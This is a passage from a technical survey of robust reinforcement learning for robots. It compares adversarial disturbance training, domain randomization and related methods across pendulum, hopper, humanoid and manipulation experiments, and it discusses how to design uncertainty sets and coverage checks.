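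The results were very different on the double pendulum, which has one link on top of the other. The adversary pushed the upper link with up to 5 N, and an episode ended with a penalty when the pendulum fell. RARL again did not do well, but Lee and Lee's method did. Its adversary gains from a bigger push only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the push, so it has less incentive to overwhelm a learner that cannot yet balance the pendulum. Under a constant force of 4 N, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with agents trained this way, and in 54% to 100% with agents trained by the other methods in the main comparison.

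The same agents also coped best with changed masses. Lee and Lee halved or doubled the mass of each link, giving nine combinations including the normal one. Their force-trained agents had the lowest cost in eight, beating even the domain randomization agents, which had trained on this range of masses. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, the force-trained agents' cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action adversary and 6.75 for RARL, the highest.

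Training with disturbance forces can therefore help when the masses change, and on this task it helped more than training with varied masses. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from tolerance of a wrong mass. On the normal double pendulum, the cost of Lee and Lee's method was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the cost after domain randomization and a thirtieth of the cost after ordinary training. In some of the other combinations, the best competitor's cost was only about twice as high as that of Lee and Lee's method. Because the method's lead was larger on the normal pendulum than on some altered ones, most of it may come from better control in general.

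The results of training with random pushes did not carry over from one pendulum to the other. On the double pendulum, random pushes produced the second-best agents in eight of the nine mass combinations. The average cost over all nine was 1.28 for random pushes and 0.89 for the learned adversary, a difference within the noise. On the single pendulum, random pushes produced the worst result of any method when the masses changed.

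### A library of methods under many changes

Chen and colleagues compared many more methods in October 2026. Their main test covers 20 algorithms and 220 altered conditions. Half of the conditions are for agents that learn by acting in the simulator and half for agents that learn offline from recorded data. They trained five agents per method on each task and scored them on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a very good one. Robust methods as a group did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe.

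Chen and colleagues also measured how much each method gained over its base algorithm, the ordinary learner it builds on. The methods that train in disturbed simulators, RARL and domain randomization, gained 6.6 points (95% interval about 4 to 10). Methods that train on false readings or rewritten experience gained 5.5 points (about 3 to 8). The intervals overlap too much to distinguish the two groups.

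That is surprising, because 106 of the 110 test conditions for agents that learn by acting changed the physics (gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction) rather than the readings. If an adversary protects only against disturbances it can produce, training on false readings shouldn't help much with these changes. But two of the three methods in that group, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while their PPO baseline trained for 2 million. The longer training, which Chen and colleagues kept because the methods' inventors had used it, may account for part of the gain.

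In a separate test on Hopper, Chen and colleagues applied different kinds of change one at a time. Two methods came out on top:

- DR-SAC, which is domain randomization with the algorithm SAC, was best when the physics changed and when commands arrived late.
- ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against false readings and has a memory of 100 steps, was best under false readings and altered commands.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the change a method is meant to target doesn't fully predict where the method does best. It predicted half of this result, since each method won in its own category. The other two wins have plausible explanations. An agent trained on false readings has in effect practised with wrong commands too. The win on delays may come from how strongly the agent reacts. DR-SAC trained with motors up to 10% stronger than normal, and an agent that has to cope with strong motors can't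 react as hard. Weaker reactions tolerate more delay, as in the example with the one-number system. The uncertainty set an adversary induces may be a better guide to where a method does best than the change it is meant to target.

RARL itself did not lead in any of the four categories. Chen and colleagues plot its individual scores without listing them, so its contribution to the 6.6 points is hard to separate from that of domain randomization. Its adversary was also fairly weak. On Hopper it could push the foot with only 5 N, while one test applied 60 N to the torso.

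### Several changes at once, delays and cameras

Because real robots rarely meet one change at a time, Chen and colleagues combined changes in friction, link mass and motor strength with shoves of 119 N, motor noise and a delay of one or two control steps. They took the ranges from an existing humanoid project and adapted them to the hopper. They tested ATLA-SA-PPO, their strongest method among those that learn by acting, and the strongest offline method. The combination did more harm than any of its parts. Among the parts, changes in physics did the most damage, but a delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds lowered the score by about two thirds on its own. A balancing robot falls if a command arrives late, whereas a robot arm that pushes an object just moves a little late. On the arm, moving the target by 25 cm along the diagonal was the second most harmful change and lowered the score by about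 a quarter.

Delays were also the weak point of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The two agents with the highest return under altered physics stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. Anyone choosing an agent by return alone would have picked one of those two.

Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. They fine-tuned it to put a battery into a computer mouse with two arms, then disturbed it in eight ways. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur, even though the blur changed the images far less than a shift in brightness that did almost no harm. They measured performance by how closely the arms followed a recorded human demonstration, not by how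 often the robot inserted the battery. The experiment also didn't include any robust training. Still, it suggests that robust training for this kind of robot shouldn't start with pushes and altered masses, because a blurred image is outside the induced set of every force, action and parameter adversary.

### Random forces on real robots

All the experiments so far were in simulation. The main evidence from real hardware comes from random forces, without a learned adversary. As described earlier, Valassakis and colleagues found in 2020 that applying random forces to a simulated arm during training prepared the policy for a real arm about as well as randomizing the physics did. How they chose the forces helps explain why.

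They first fitted the simulated arm's controller settings and joint friction to recordings of the real one. They then wrote a simple fixed controller for each task and ran it several times on the real arm and in the simulator. They adjusted the range of the random forces by trial and error until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they allowed at most two more rounds of adjustment. They used the same procedure for domain randomization.

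The size of the forces therefore came from measurements of the real robot, in a rough version of the conformance methods that control engineers use. The limit of two adjustments also favours the simpler method, because a few rounds of trial and error can tune about ten ranges much better than dozens. Valassakis and colleagues were interested in this case of limited tuning, and they say that the tuning behind published successes with domain randomization tends to go unreported. Their result doesn't rule out that randomized physics would perform better after months of work.

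The experiments also included a version with noise and delays in the sensor readings, which adds 2 to 7 settings. Random forces change only how the arm moves, so they don't simulate a camera that reports an object's position slightly late.

Later work on walking robots has moved from forces that change at every step to constant joint torques, used by Campanaro and colleagues, and state-dependent torques, used by Cha and colleagues, and the robots performed better. Both changes make the disturbance more like a real modelling error, which persists and varies with the motion. If random forces helped only by perturbing the robot, these changes shouldn't have made much difference.

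### What else could explain the gains?

One rival explanation, which Valassakis and colleagues offered for their random forces, is that disturbances expose the agent to more states. The system $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$ from the earlier sections shows how this can work. Suppose every training episode starts with $x$ within 0.1 of zero. A good agent brings $x$ to zero in one step, so without disturbances it never sees a state beyond 0.1. If the real system carries a load that adds 0.3 at every step, the state goes to 0.3, where a neural network trained only on values up to 0.1 might do anything. If training had included random pushes between −1 and 1, the agent would have met states near 0.3 many times and learned to respond with $u = -0.36$, which holds $x$ at 0.3 under the load. The pushes average to zero and don't imitate the steady load, but they help because they take the agent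 to the states that the load will produce.

Lee and Lee's pendulum experiments fit this account well, since every episode began almost perfectly upright. The account also fits their finding that random pushes improved the double pendulum's performance under normal conditions, where there was no change that the pushes could resemble. Their agents trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with five million in the 2024 benchmark, and an agent that has barely learned to balance has much to gain from extra variety.

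Seeing more states can't help, however, when the changed robot needs a different action in the same state. A cart of twice the mass, for example, needs twice the force for the same acceleration. One could separate the effect of seeing more states from the effect of disturbed dynamics by training an agent without disturbances but starting its episodes in states that disturbed agents had visited. If it handled a new mass as well as the disturbed agents did, the disturbances would have helped only by widening the range of states. The agents that Lee and Lee trained with random forces come closest to this control, but random forces both widen the range of states and disturb the dynamics.

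The underlying algorithm can matter more than the adversary. In Tanabe and colleagues' experiments on Ant with uncertain torso mass, the same method had a worst-case return of 3,840 when built on TD3 and 1,280 when built on the older DDPG. Their table compares RARL on DDPG with domain randomization on TD3, so much of the gap between those two may come from the underlying algorithms. Among the offline methods Chen and colleagues tested, three that learn a model of the robot's dynamics scored 9.8 points above the average ordinary algorithm but only 2.5 points above the algorithm they all build on, so about three quarters of their apparent advantage came from a good choice of base algorithm. The comparison between DR-SAC and ATLA-SA-PPO has the same problem, because SAC-type algorithms generally did better on the running and hopping tasks with or without robust training.

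The amount of learning also differs, even when the number of steps is the same. In Lee and Lee's version of RARL, the agent and the adversary took turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, so the agent learned during only about half of its training. The agent in Lee and Lee's own method learned at every step.

The budgets are perhaps the least comparable part of these studies. On the single pendulum, Lee and Lee drew the random pushes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 N and limited the learned adversary to 2.5 N, so about 40% of the random pushes were stronger than any the adversary could apply. On the double pendulum the adversary's limit was 5 N, and only about 10% of the random pushes exceeded it. Training with random pushes worked badly on the first task and well on the second, so the size of the pushes may have mattered more than their randomness.

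The action adversaries had $\alpha = 0.1$ on both tasks. The single pendulum's motor can push the cart with 300 N, so a tenth of its range is 30 N, twelve times the force adversary's limit of 2.5 N. A 30 N force on the cart isn't twelve times as harmful as 2.5 N on the pole, but it is still a large disturbance. The agents trained against it were several times worse than the ordinary agent even on an unaltered pendulum. With a smaller $\alpha$, their results for changed masses might have been quite different.

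## How should one choose what the adversary controls?

The coverage condition suggests starting from the changes the robot is likely to meet and giving the adversary controls that can reproduce them. Researchers often do the reverse, picking a convenient disturbance, training against it and then finding out which changes the agent tolerates.

### From expected changes to controls

Chen and colleagues describe every disturbance in their library by where it enters the loop, what it alters, how large it is and when it takes a new value. A designer can use the same entries to plan training. For a walking delivery robot, the plan might look like this:

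| Expected change | Where it enters | What the adversary sets | When it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on the back | dynamics | mass and position of the parcel | between episodes |
| Wet floor | foot contact | friction coefficient | every few steps |
| Ageing motors | between command and torque | strength of each motor | between episodes |
| Late commands | timing | length of the delay | between episodes, with small variations |
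| Miscalibrated joint sensor | observation | offset of the reading | between episodes |
| Play in the gears | dynamics, but the simulator has no setting for it | joint torques that depend on state and command | every step, by a fixed rule |

If the simulator has a setting for the uncertain quantity, such as the mass of a parcel the robot carries, the adversary should control that setting. With the right mass, the simulated robot moves correctly in every state and under every command, so nobody has to work out an equivalent force or a budget for it. Varying only the mass also excludes disturbances that no parcel could cause, such as a sideways shove while the robot stands still.

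The adversary should apply forces for the case in the last row of the table and for similar cases. These forces should depend on the state and the command, as real modelling errors do. Their budget should grow with the signal that drives the error, as the small-gain theorem suggests.

If the adversary alters commands, the way its command combines with the agent's also matters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues, 2020) limits the agent's command to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25, then adds them without limiting the sum. The adversary can therefore imitate a motor that is up to 25% too weak or too strong, even at full command. The blend in Tessler and colleagues' noisy game can't imitate a stronger motor at full command.

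Economists have names for the difference between the last row and the others. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the decision maker trusts that a set of models contains the true one but doesn't know which one, from misspecification, where the truth may lie outside the set. A range of masses deals with ambiguity. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, deal with both by surrounding a family of "structured" models, which have a few unknown parameters, with "unstructured" alternatives that are statistically close to them. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) calls the unstructured models a "protective belt". For the delivery robot, one adversary would set the parcel and the friction, and a second would add small forces to the resulting system.

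### A simple rule for the extra forces

The second adversary needs a rule that turns states and commands into disturbances, and a simple rule may work better than a clever one. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, let an adversary shift the next state slightly in the agent's learning updates. With every state variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the shift could be at most 0.0067 long. They compared three ways of choosing it:

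- a learned linear function of the state and the command
- a step in the direction in which the agent's own value estimate falls fastest
- random noise.

They then scaled the robots' masses and friction, which had stayed fixed in training. The linear adversary gave the most consistent improvement. It helped on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant whether mass or friction changed, with little loss of performance on the unaltered robots, but it didn't help on HalfCheetah or Humanoid.

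Stanton and colleagues suspect that the second method fails because value estimates are biased, so the slope of those estimates may point to states where they are unreliable instead of states that are harmful. The linear rule may also succeed for a physical reason. The force that mimics an error in a cart's mass is exactly proportional to the command, so a linear rule can reproduce it, unlike random noise.

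The researchers used the same limit for all five robots. They suggest choosing, for each robot, the largest limit that doesn't noticeably lower its performance in normal conditions. This is easy to do during training, but it doesn't show whether the limit is large enough for the changes the robot will meet.

### Timing and correlations

Each quantity the adversary controls should change about as often as it does in reality. If the adversary can change the robot's mass at every step when the real mass stays constant, the agent becomes too cautious. The designer should also preserve links between quantities. For example, a parcel raises both the robot's mass and its centre of mass, and a cold battery weakens all the motors at once. If the adversary chooses the parcel or the battery voltage and the simulator works out the effects, training includes only combinations that a real cause could produce.

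A single learned adversary also prepares an agent poorly for lasting disturbances. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot that walks east while the adversary supplies a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary's rule is deterministic, the wind always comes from the same side in any given state, so the agent learns to lean against it and may become unstable when the wind is absent. Adding randomness at every step doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out on average. The agent should instead learn to expect a steady wind that could come from either side.

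Vinitsky and colleagues achieved this by training several adversaries and drawing one at random for each episode. They then tested the agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while those trained against three were generally robust to unfamiliar adversaries too.

### Ranges from data

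The ranges should come from measurements, such as the weights of typical parcels and tests of worn motors. In control engineering, Gevers describes building the uncertainty set from a separate validation experiment, run under conditions chosen to suit the controller's purpose. For the delivery robot, this means recording it while it carries parcels over real floors, not only while it moves its joints on a test stand.

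Adding extreme values to be safe can lower average performance. Vinitsky and colleagues trained HalfCheetah with varied torso mass and with friction drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value. Tested on the same range, the randomized agent earned 3,864 on average, compared with 5,659 for an agent that had never seen altered friction. It did better at the lowest friction values but much worse at the rest. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, randomization produced the most robust agent. But if real floors do vary ninefold in friction, a narrower range leaves out conditions the robot may meet, and the robot probably needs memory or a sensor that helps it recognise the floor.

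### A coverage check

Before training, the designer can test whether the chosen controls reproduce the expected changes. The test needs recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ from the real robot or from a simulator with the change built in. For each one, the designer puts the nominal simulator in state $s_i$, applies $a_i$ and searches for the allowed disturbance that brings the next state closest to the recorded one:

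$$e_i = \min_{w \in W} \big\| D^{-1}\big(f(s_i, a_i, w) - s'_i\big) \big\|$$

Here $f$ is the simulator's prediction, and $D$ scales each state variable by its measurement noise, so a remainder $e_i$ well above 1 is a real mismatch.

The cart from earlier has a mass of 1 kg in the simulator and 2 kg in reality, and its adversary is limited to 2.5 N. When the agent pushes with 5 N, the best disturbance is −2.5 N, which makes the simulated acceleration match the real one. When the agent pushes with 10 N, the real cart accelerates at 5 m/s², but the simulated one still accelerates at 7.5 m/s² under the strongest opposing disturbance. The check therefore shows that the budget is too small, but only for strong pushes. For a hopper with a heavier torso and an adversary that pushes its foot, some mismatch would remain at any budget.

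The remainder can be large at a few moments, such as landings, even when the average is small, so the designer should also report the largest remainders and when they occur. If the adversary sets a constant once per episode, the search has to find one value that fits the whole recording. If matching the recording requires different disturbances at different times for the same state and command, the real robot has a hidden variable or a delay.

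A huge budget passes this test easily, so the designer should also check how much of $W$ is needed to match the recordings. If the matching forces never exceed 20 N, a limit of 200 N mostly adds disturbances that the robot won't meet.

Control engineers call this kind of test model validation. They ask whether some noise and some model error, both within their assumed limits, could have produced the measurements. *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) addresses the gap between robust control, which allows for both noise and model error, and the most popular methods for fitting models to data, which attribute all uncertainty to noise. As with conformance, passing the test doesn't prove that the set is large enough.

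Lim, Trotoux and Doyle (1999), in *Performance Validation of the Caltech Ducted-Fan at a Fixed Operating Point*, built uncertainty sets from data measured on real hardware, used them to predict how well a given controller would perform, and compared the prediction with the measured performance. Someone who trains a robot against an adversary could likewise compare the predicted worst-case return with the return measured on the robot.

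### Adversaries that reweight outcomes

Some adversaries don't push anything. They make the simulator's bad outcomes more likely and its good ones less likely, and the designer limits how far the new probabilities $q$ may depart from the nominal ones $p$. The usual measure is relative entropy:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')}$$

The unit is the nat. Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study zero-sum games with this limit.

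In the bridge example, if the bridge collapses with probability 0.1 in the simulator, the adversary can raise this to 0.6 with a KL divergence of 0.75 nats. If the nominal probability is 0.01, raising it to 0.6 takes 2.1 nats. If the simulator's bridge never collapses, the divergence is infinite, so training under any finite limit leaves the traveller unprepared for a collapse. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), an economics paper about lenders who distrust their own forecasts, states formally that every event with probability zero under the nominal model must keep probability zero.

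This is a serious limitation in robotics, because many physics simulators are deterministic. They predict a single next state with probability 1, which leaves the adversary nothing to reweight. The designer can add random noise to the simulator, but then the amount of noise determines what the budget can buy. For a Gaussian next state with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the mean by $\delta$ costs

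$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The same physical error, a mean shift of 0.5, produces a KL divergence of 12.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.1 but only 0.125 nats if $\sigma$ is 1. An adversary limited to 0.125 nats per step can therefore shift the mean by up to 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

These penalties make sense as a measure of evidence. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes relative entropy as measuring how far an alternative can lie from the assumed model before it is dismissed as implausible. If the shift of 0.5 were real and $\sigma$ were 0.1, a single recorded step would typically favour the shifted model by a factor of about 270,000. With $\sigma = 1$, it would take a hundred steps to provide as much evidence. Relative entropy therefore suits errors that the engineer's data were too noisy to reveal. It is poorly suited to the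 added weight of a parcel, which is easy to detect but wasn't there when the engineer collected the data.

Combining structured and unstructured models gives a game with two adversaries:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{q \in Q} \; \min_{p} \; \big[ R(\pi, p) + \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, q) \big]$$

The first adversary picks a model $q$ from the structured set $Q$, for instance by choosing the robot's mass. The second may replace $q with any model $p$, but is penalized by $\lambda$ for each nat of difference between $p$ and $q$. As $\lambda$ grows, the second adversary has less effect, and the problem approaches the ordinary robust problem over $Q$.

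### Moving outcomes instead of reweighting them

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Shifting a Gaussian by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 whatever its standard deviation, and the distance stays finite when the adversary gives some probability to a collapse that the simulator rules out. However, the designer has to define the distance between states, and there is no obvious way to weigh a centimetre of height against a degree of tilt.

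Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) use a generalisation of this distance in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*. They prove that, under mild conditions, the worst model within the limit comes from moving each simulated next state to a worse one. A network learns these moves and applies them only when the agent updates its value estimates. The robot never experiences them, so the method also suits training on real hardware, where a live adversary could cause damage.

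The distance measures percentage changes in each variable's movement. Doubling the cart's mass, for example, halves every change in velocity, a perturbation of −50%. This adversary can only scale movement that already occurs, so it can't make a stationary robot start to slide.

Queeney and colleagues tested five simulated tasks in which the robot had to keep its unsafe steps to at most 100 out of 1,000. They trained five agents per method, then altered the robots:

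| Training | Test cases within the safety limit | Reward relative to no robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 51% | 1.00 |
| Perturbed next states, 2% on average | 87% | 1.06 |
| Probabilistic action adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 |
| Probabilistic action adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 |
| Randomization of the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 |
| Randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |

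Randomizing the tested parameter gave the highest reward, but these agents were less safe than those trained with an adversary, probably because training with randomization optimizes average performance. Randomizing a different parameter barely improved safety.

A third option is to let the adversary choose among learned models of the robot. In the library of Chen and colleagues, RAMBO adjusts one learned model to harm the agent as far as the recorded data allow, while ROMB chooses harmful predictions from several models trained on the same data. The models disagree most where data are scarce, so these methods guard mainly against gaps in the recordings. If the robot never carried a parcel during recording, the models may all predict that a loaded robot moves like an unloaded one.

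### Robustness from random actions

One widely used method has an adversary built into its mathematics. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, measured by the entropy of its action distribution. SAC, the base algorithm in several of the experiments above, works this way. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this training maximises a lower bound on a worst-case return, and described the set of transition models that the bound covers. A model $\tilde p$ belongs to the set if the following quantity, averaged over the agent's trajectories, stays within a budget:

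$$\sum_t \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t, a)} \, da \, ds'$$

The budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy bonus covers more models. The formula has the nominal model in the numerator, so it treats impossible outcomes differently from the relative entropy above. A model that adds an outcome the simulator rules out requires only a finite budget, while one that removes a possible outcome may require an infinite budget.

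The theorem is hard to use as a design tool. To make a policy robust on a reward $r$, one has to train it on a more pessimistic reward, based on $\log r$ and the randomness of the next state. The proof also requires transitions with finite entropy, so it doesn't cover deterministic simulators with continuous states. Eysenbach and Levine say they don't know how their robust set relates to the sets used in H-infinity control or to those based on relative entropy.

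Their experiments are more encouraging. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. Both kinds of agent coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm. When masses were changed, the maximum-entropy agent did about as well as the two action adversaries of Tessler and colleagues, or better, as long as its entropy bonus was large. Raising the bonus takes one line of code, so it makes sense to try it before building an adversary.

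### When the adversary can make the task impossible

A wide set of conditions may include some under which no agent can succeed. An adversary that finds them will keep choosing them, and the agent then learns nothing useful.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, show this in a small grid world surrounded by lava. The agent loses a point per step until it finds a hidden goal, for at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. The adversary can hide the goal in the lava, and under the ordinary worst-case objective it always does. The agent then learns to jump straight into the lava, because it would lose more points by searching. Domain randomization leads to the same behaviour, since most of the possible goal positions are in the lava.

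One remedy is to reward the adversary for regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return. An impossible task has little or no regret, so the adversary gains little or nothing by choosing it. But the task with the largest regret isn't necessarily the one where the agent does worst. Suppose an agent earns 60 out of a possible 100 on dry floors and 5 out of a possible 20 on ice. The regret is 40 on dry floors and 15 on ice, so this adversary would choose dry floors.

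Lanier and colleagues instead keep the worst-case objective and penalise the adversary for infeasible conditions. They call a condition feasible if some agent trained for it can earn at least a chosen return $\lambda$. In the lava world, this method gave the best worst-case score over feasible goals. They also tested it on three running and hopping robots, where the adversary set the distribution of random pushes on the torso. The ordinary worst-case objective consistently failed in these tests. Randomization and regret did well for some values of $\lambda$, while the feasible adversary did well for all the values tested.

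The method takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate agent for every condition it considers, and it finds those conditions by random search. The designer also has to be sure that $\lambda$ isn't so high that it excludes conditions the robot will meet. Even then, a single agent may not be able to handle all the conditions that are feasible individually. In the earlier example with two unlabelled actions, an agent that knows the labels can always earn the full reward, but an agent without memory that doesn't know them can guarantee only half.

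The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the disturbance from state to state. At each state and action, an agent adapted to the attack must still be able to recover a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and the undisturbed value. If those values are 20 and 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the agent must be able to achieve a return of at least 68. The attack can therefore be strong in open terrain but must be weak on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross.

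The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. In the collapsing-bridge example, crossing is worth 10 normally and 4 in the worst case, and the detour is always worth 6. If the attacks use their full allowance, crossing is worth $4 + 6\alpha$, so the agent takes the detour only if $\alpha$ is below one third. In the experiments, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 worked best, and agents trained this way did better than those trained with fixed or uniformly random attack strengths. But the experiments covered only false sensor readings, so nobody yet knows whether the method helps with parcels or slippery floors.

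### When to leave the adversary out

Domain randomization may be enough if the simulator has a setting for every important change and measurements provide the ranges. It avoids the instability of training two players, and it gave the best average return in both *RRLS* and the tests by Queeney and colleagues.

An adversary is more useful than random sampling when rare failures have serious consequences, or when there are too many parameters for sampling to find the harmful combinations. EPOpt is a compromise between the two, since it randomizes the parameters but learns only from the worst episodes.

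Trying randomization first also shows whether the measured parameters need an adversary. If the randomized agent's worst result over the measured range is acceptable, they don't, and the designer can save the effort for errors that the simulator can't represent.

### Tests with changes left out of training

The robot will probably meet something that isn't on the designer's list, however carefully the list was made. The only way to estimate how the robot will cope is to test it on changes that weren't used in training or tuning.

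Vinitsky and colleagues kept these stages apart. They tuned each method on robots with altered torso mass and overall friction, then trained ten agents with the chosen settings and tested them on eight new combinations. In these, some body parts had the highest friction in the range and the others the lowest. The average rewards were:

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
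| One action adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three action adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five action adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries worked much better than training against one on Hopper, and somewhat better on HalfCheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an action adversary may be unable to represent the test conditions, which may have limited its results. A coverage check could determine whether it can represent them.

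The test is still fairly easy, because friction had already varied in the randomized agents' training and in the tuning of every method. A harder test leaves a whole type of change out of training. For the delivery robot, the designer could train without delays and test with them, then train without parcels and test with them, and so on for each row of the table. The final agent trains on every row, but the scores of the agents that each missed one indicate how it may handle a change that nobody listed. Those scores may well be low, since randomizing the wrong parameter raised the share of safe test cases only from 51% to 55%.
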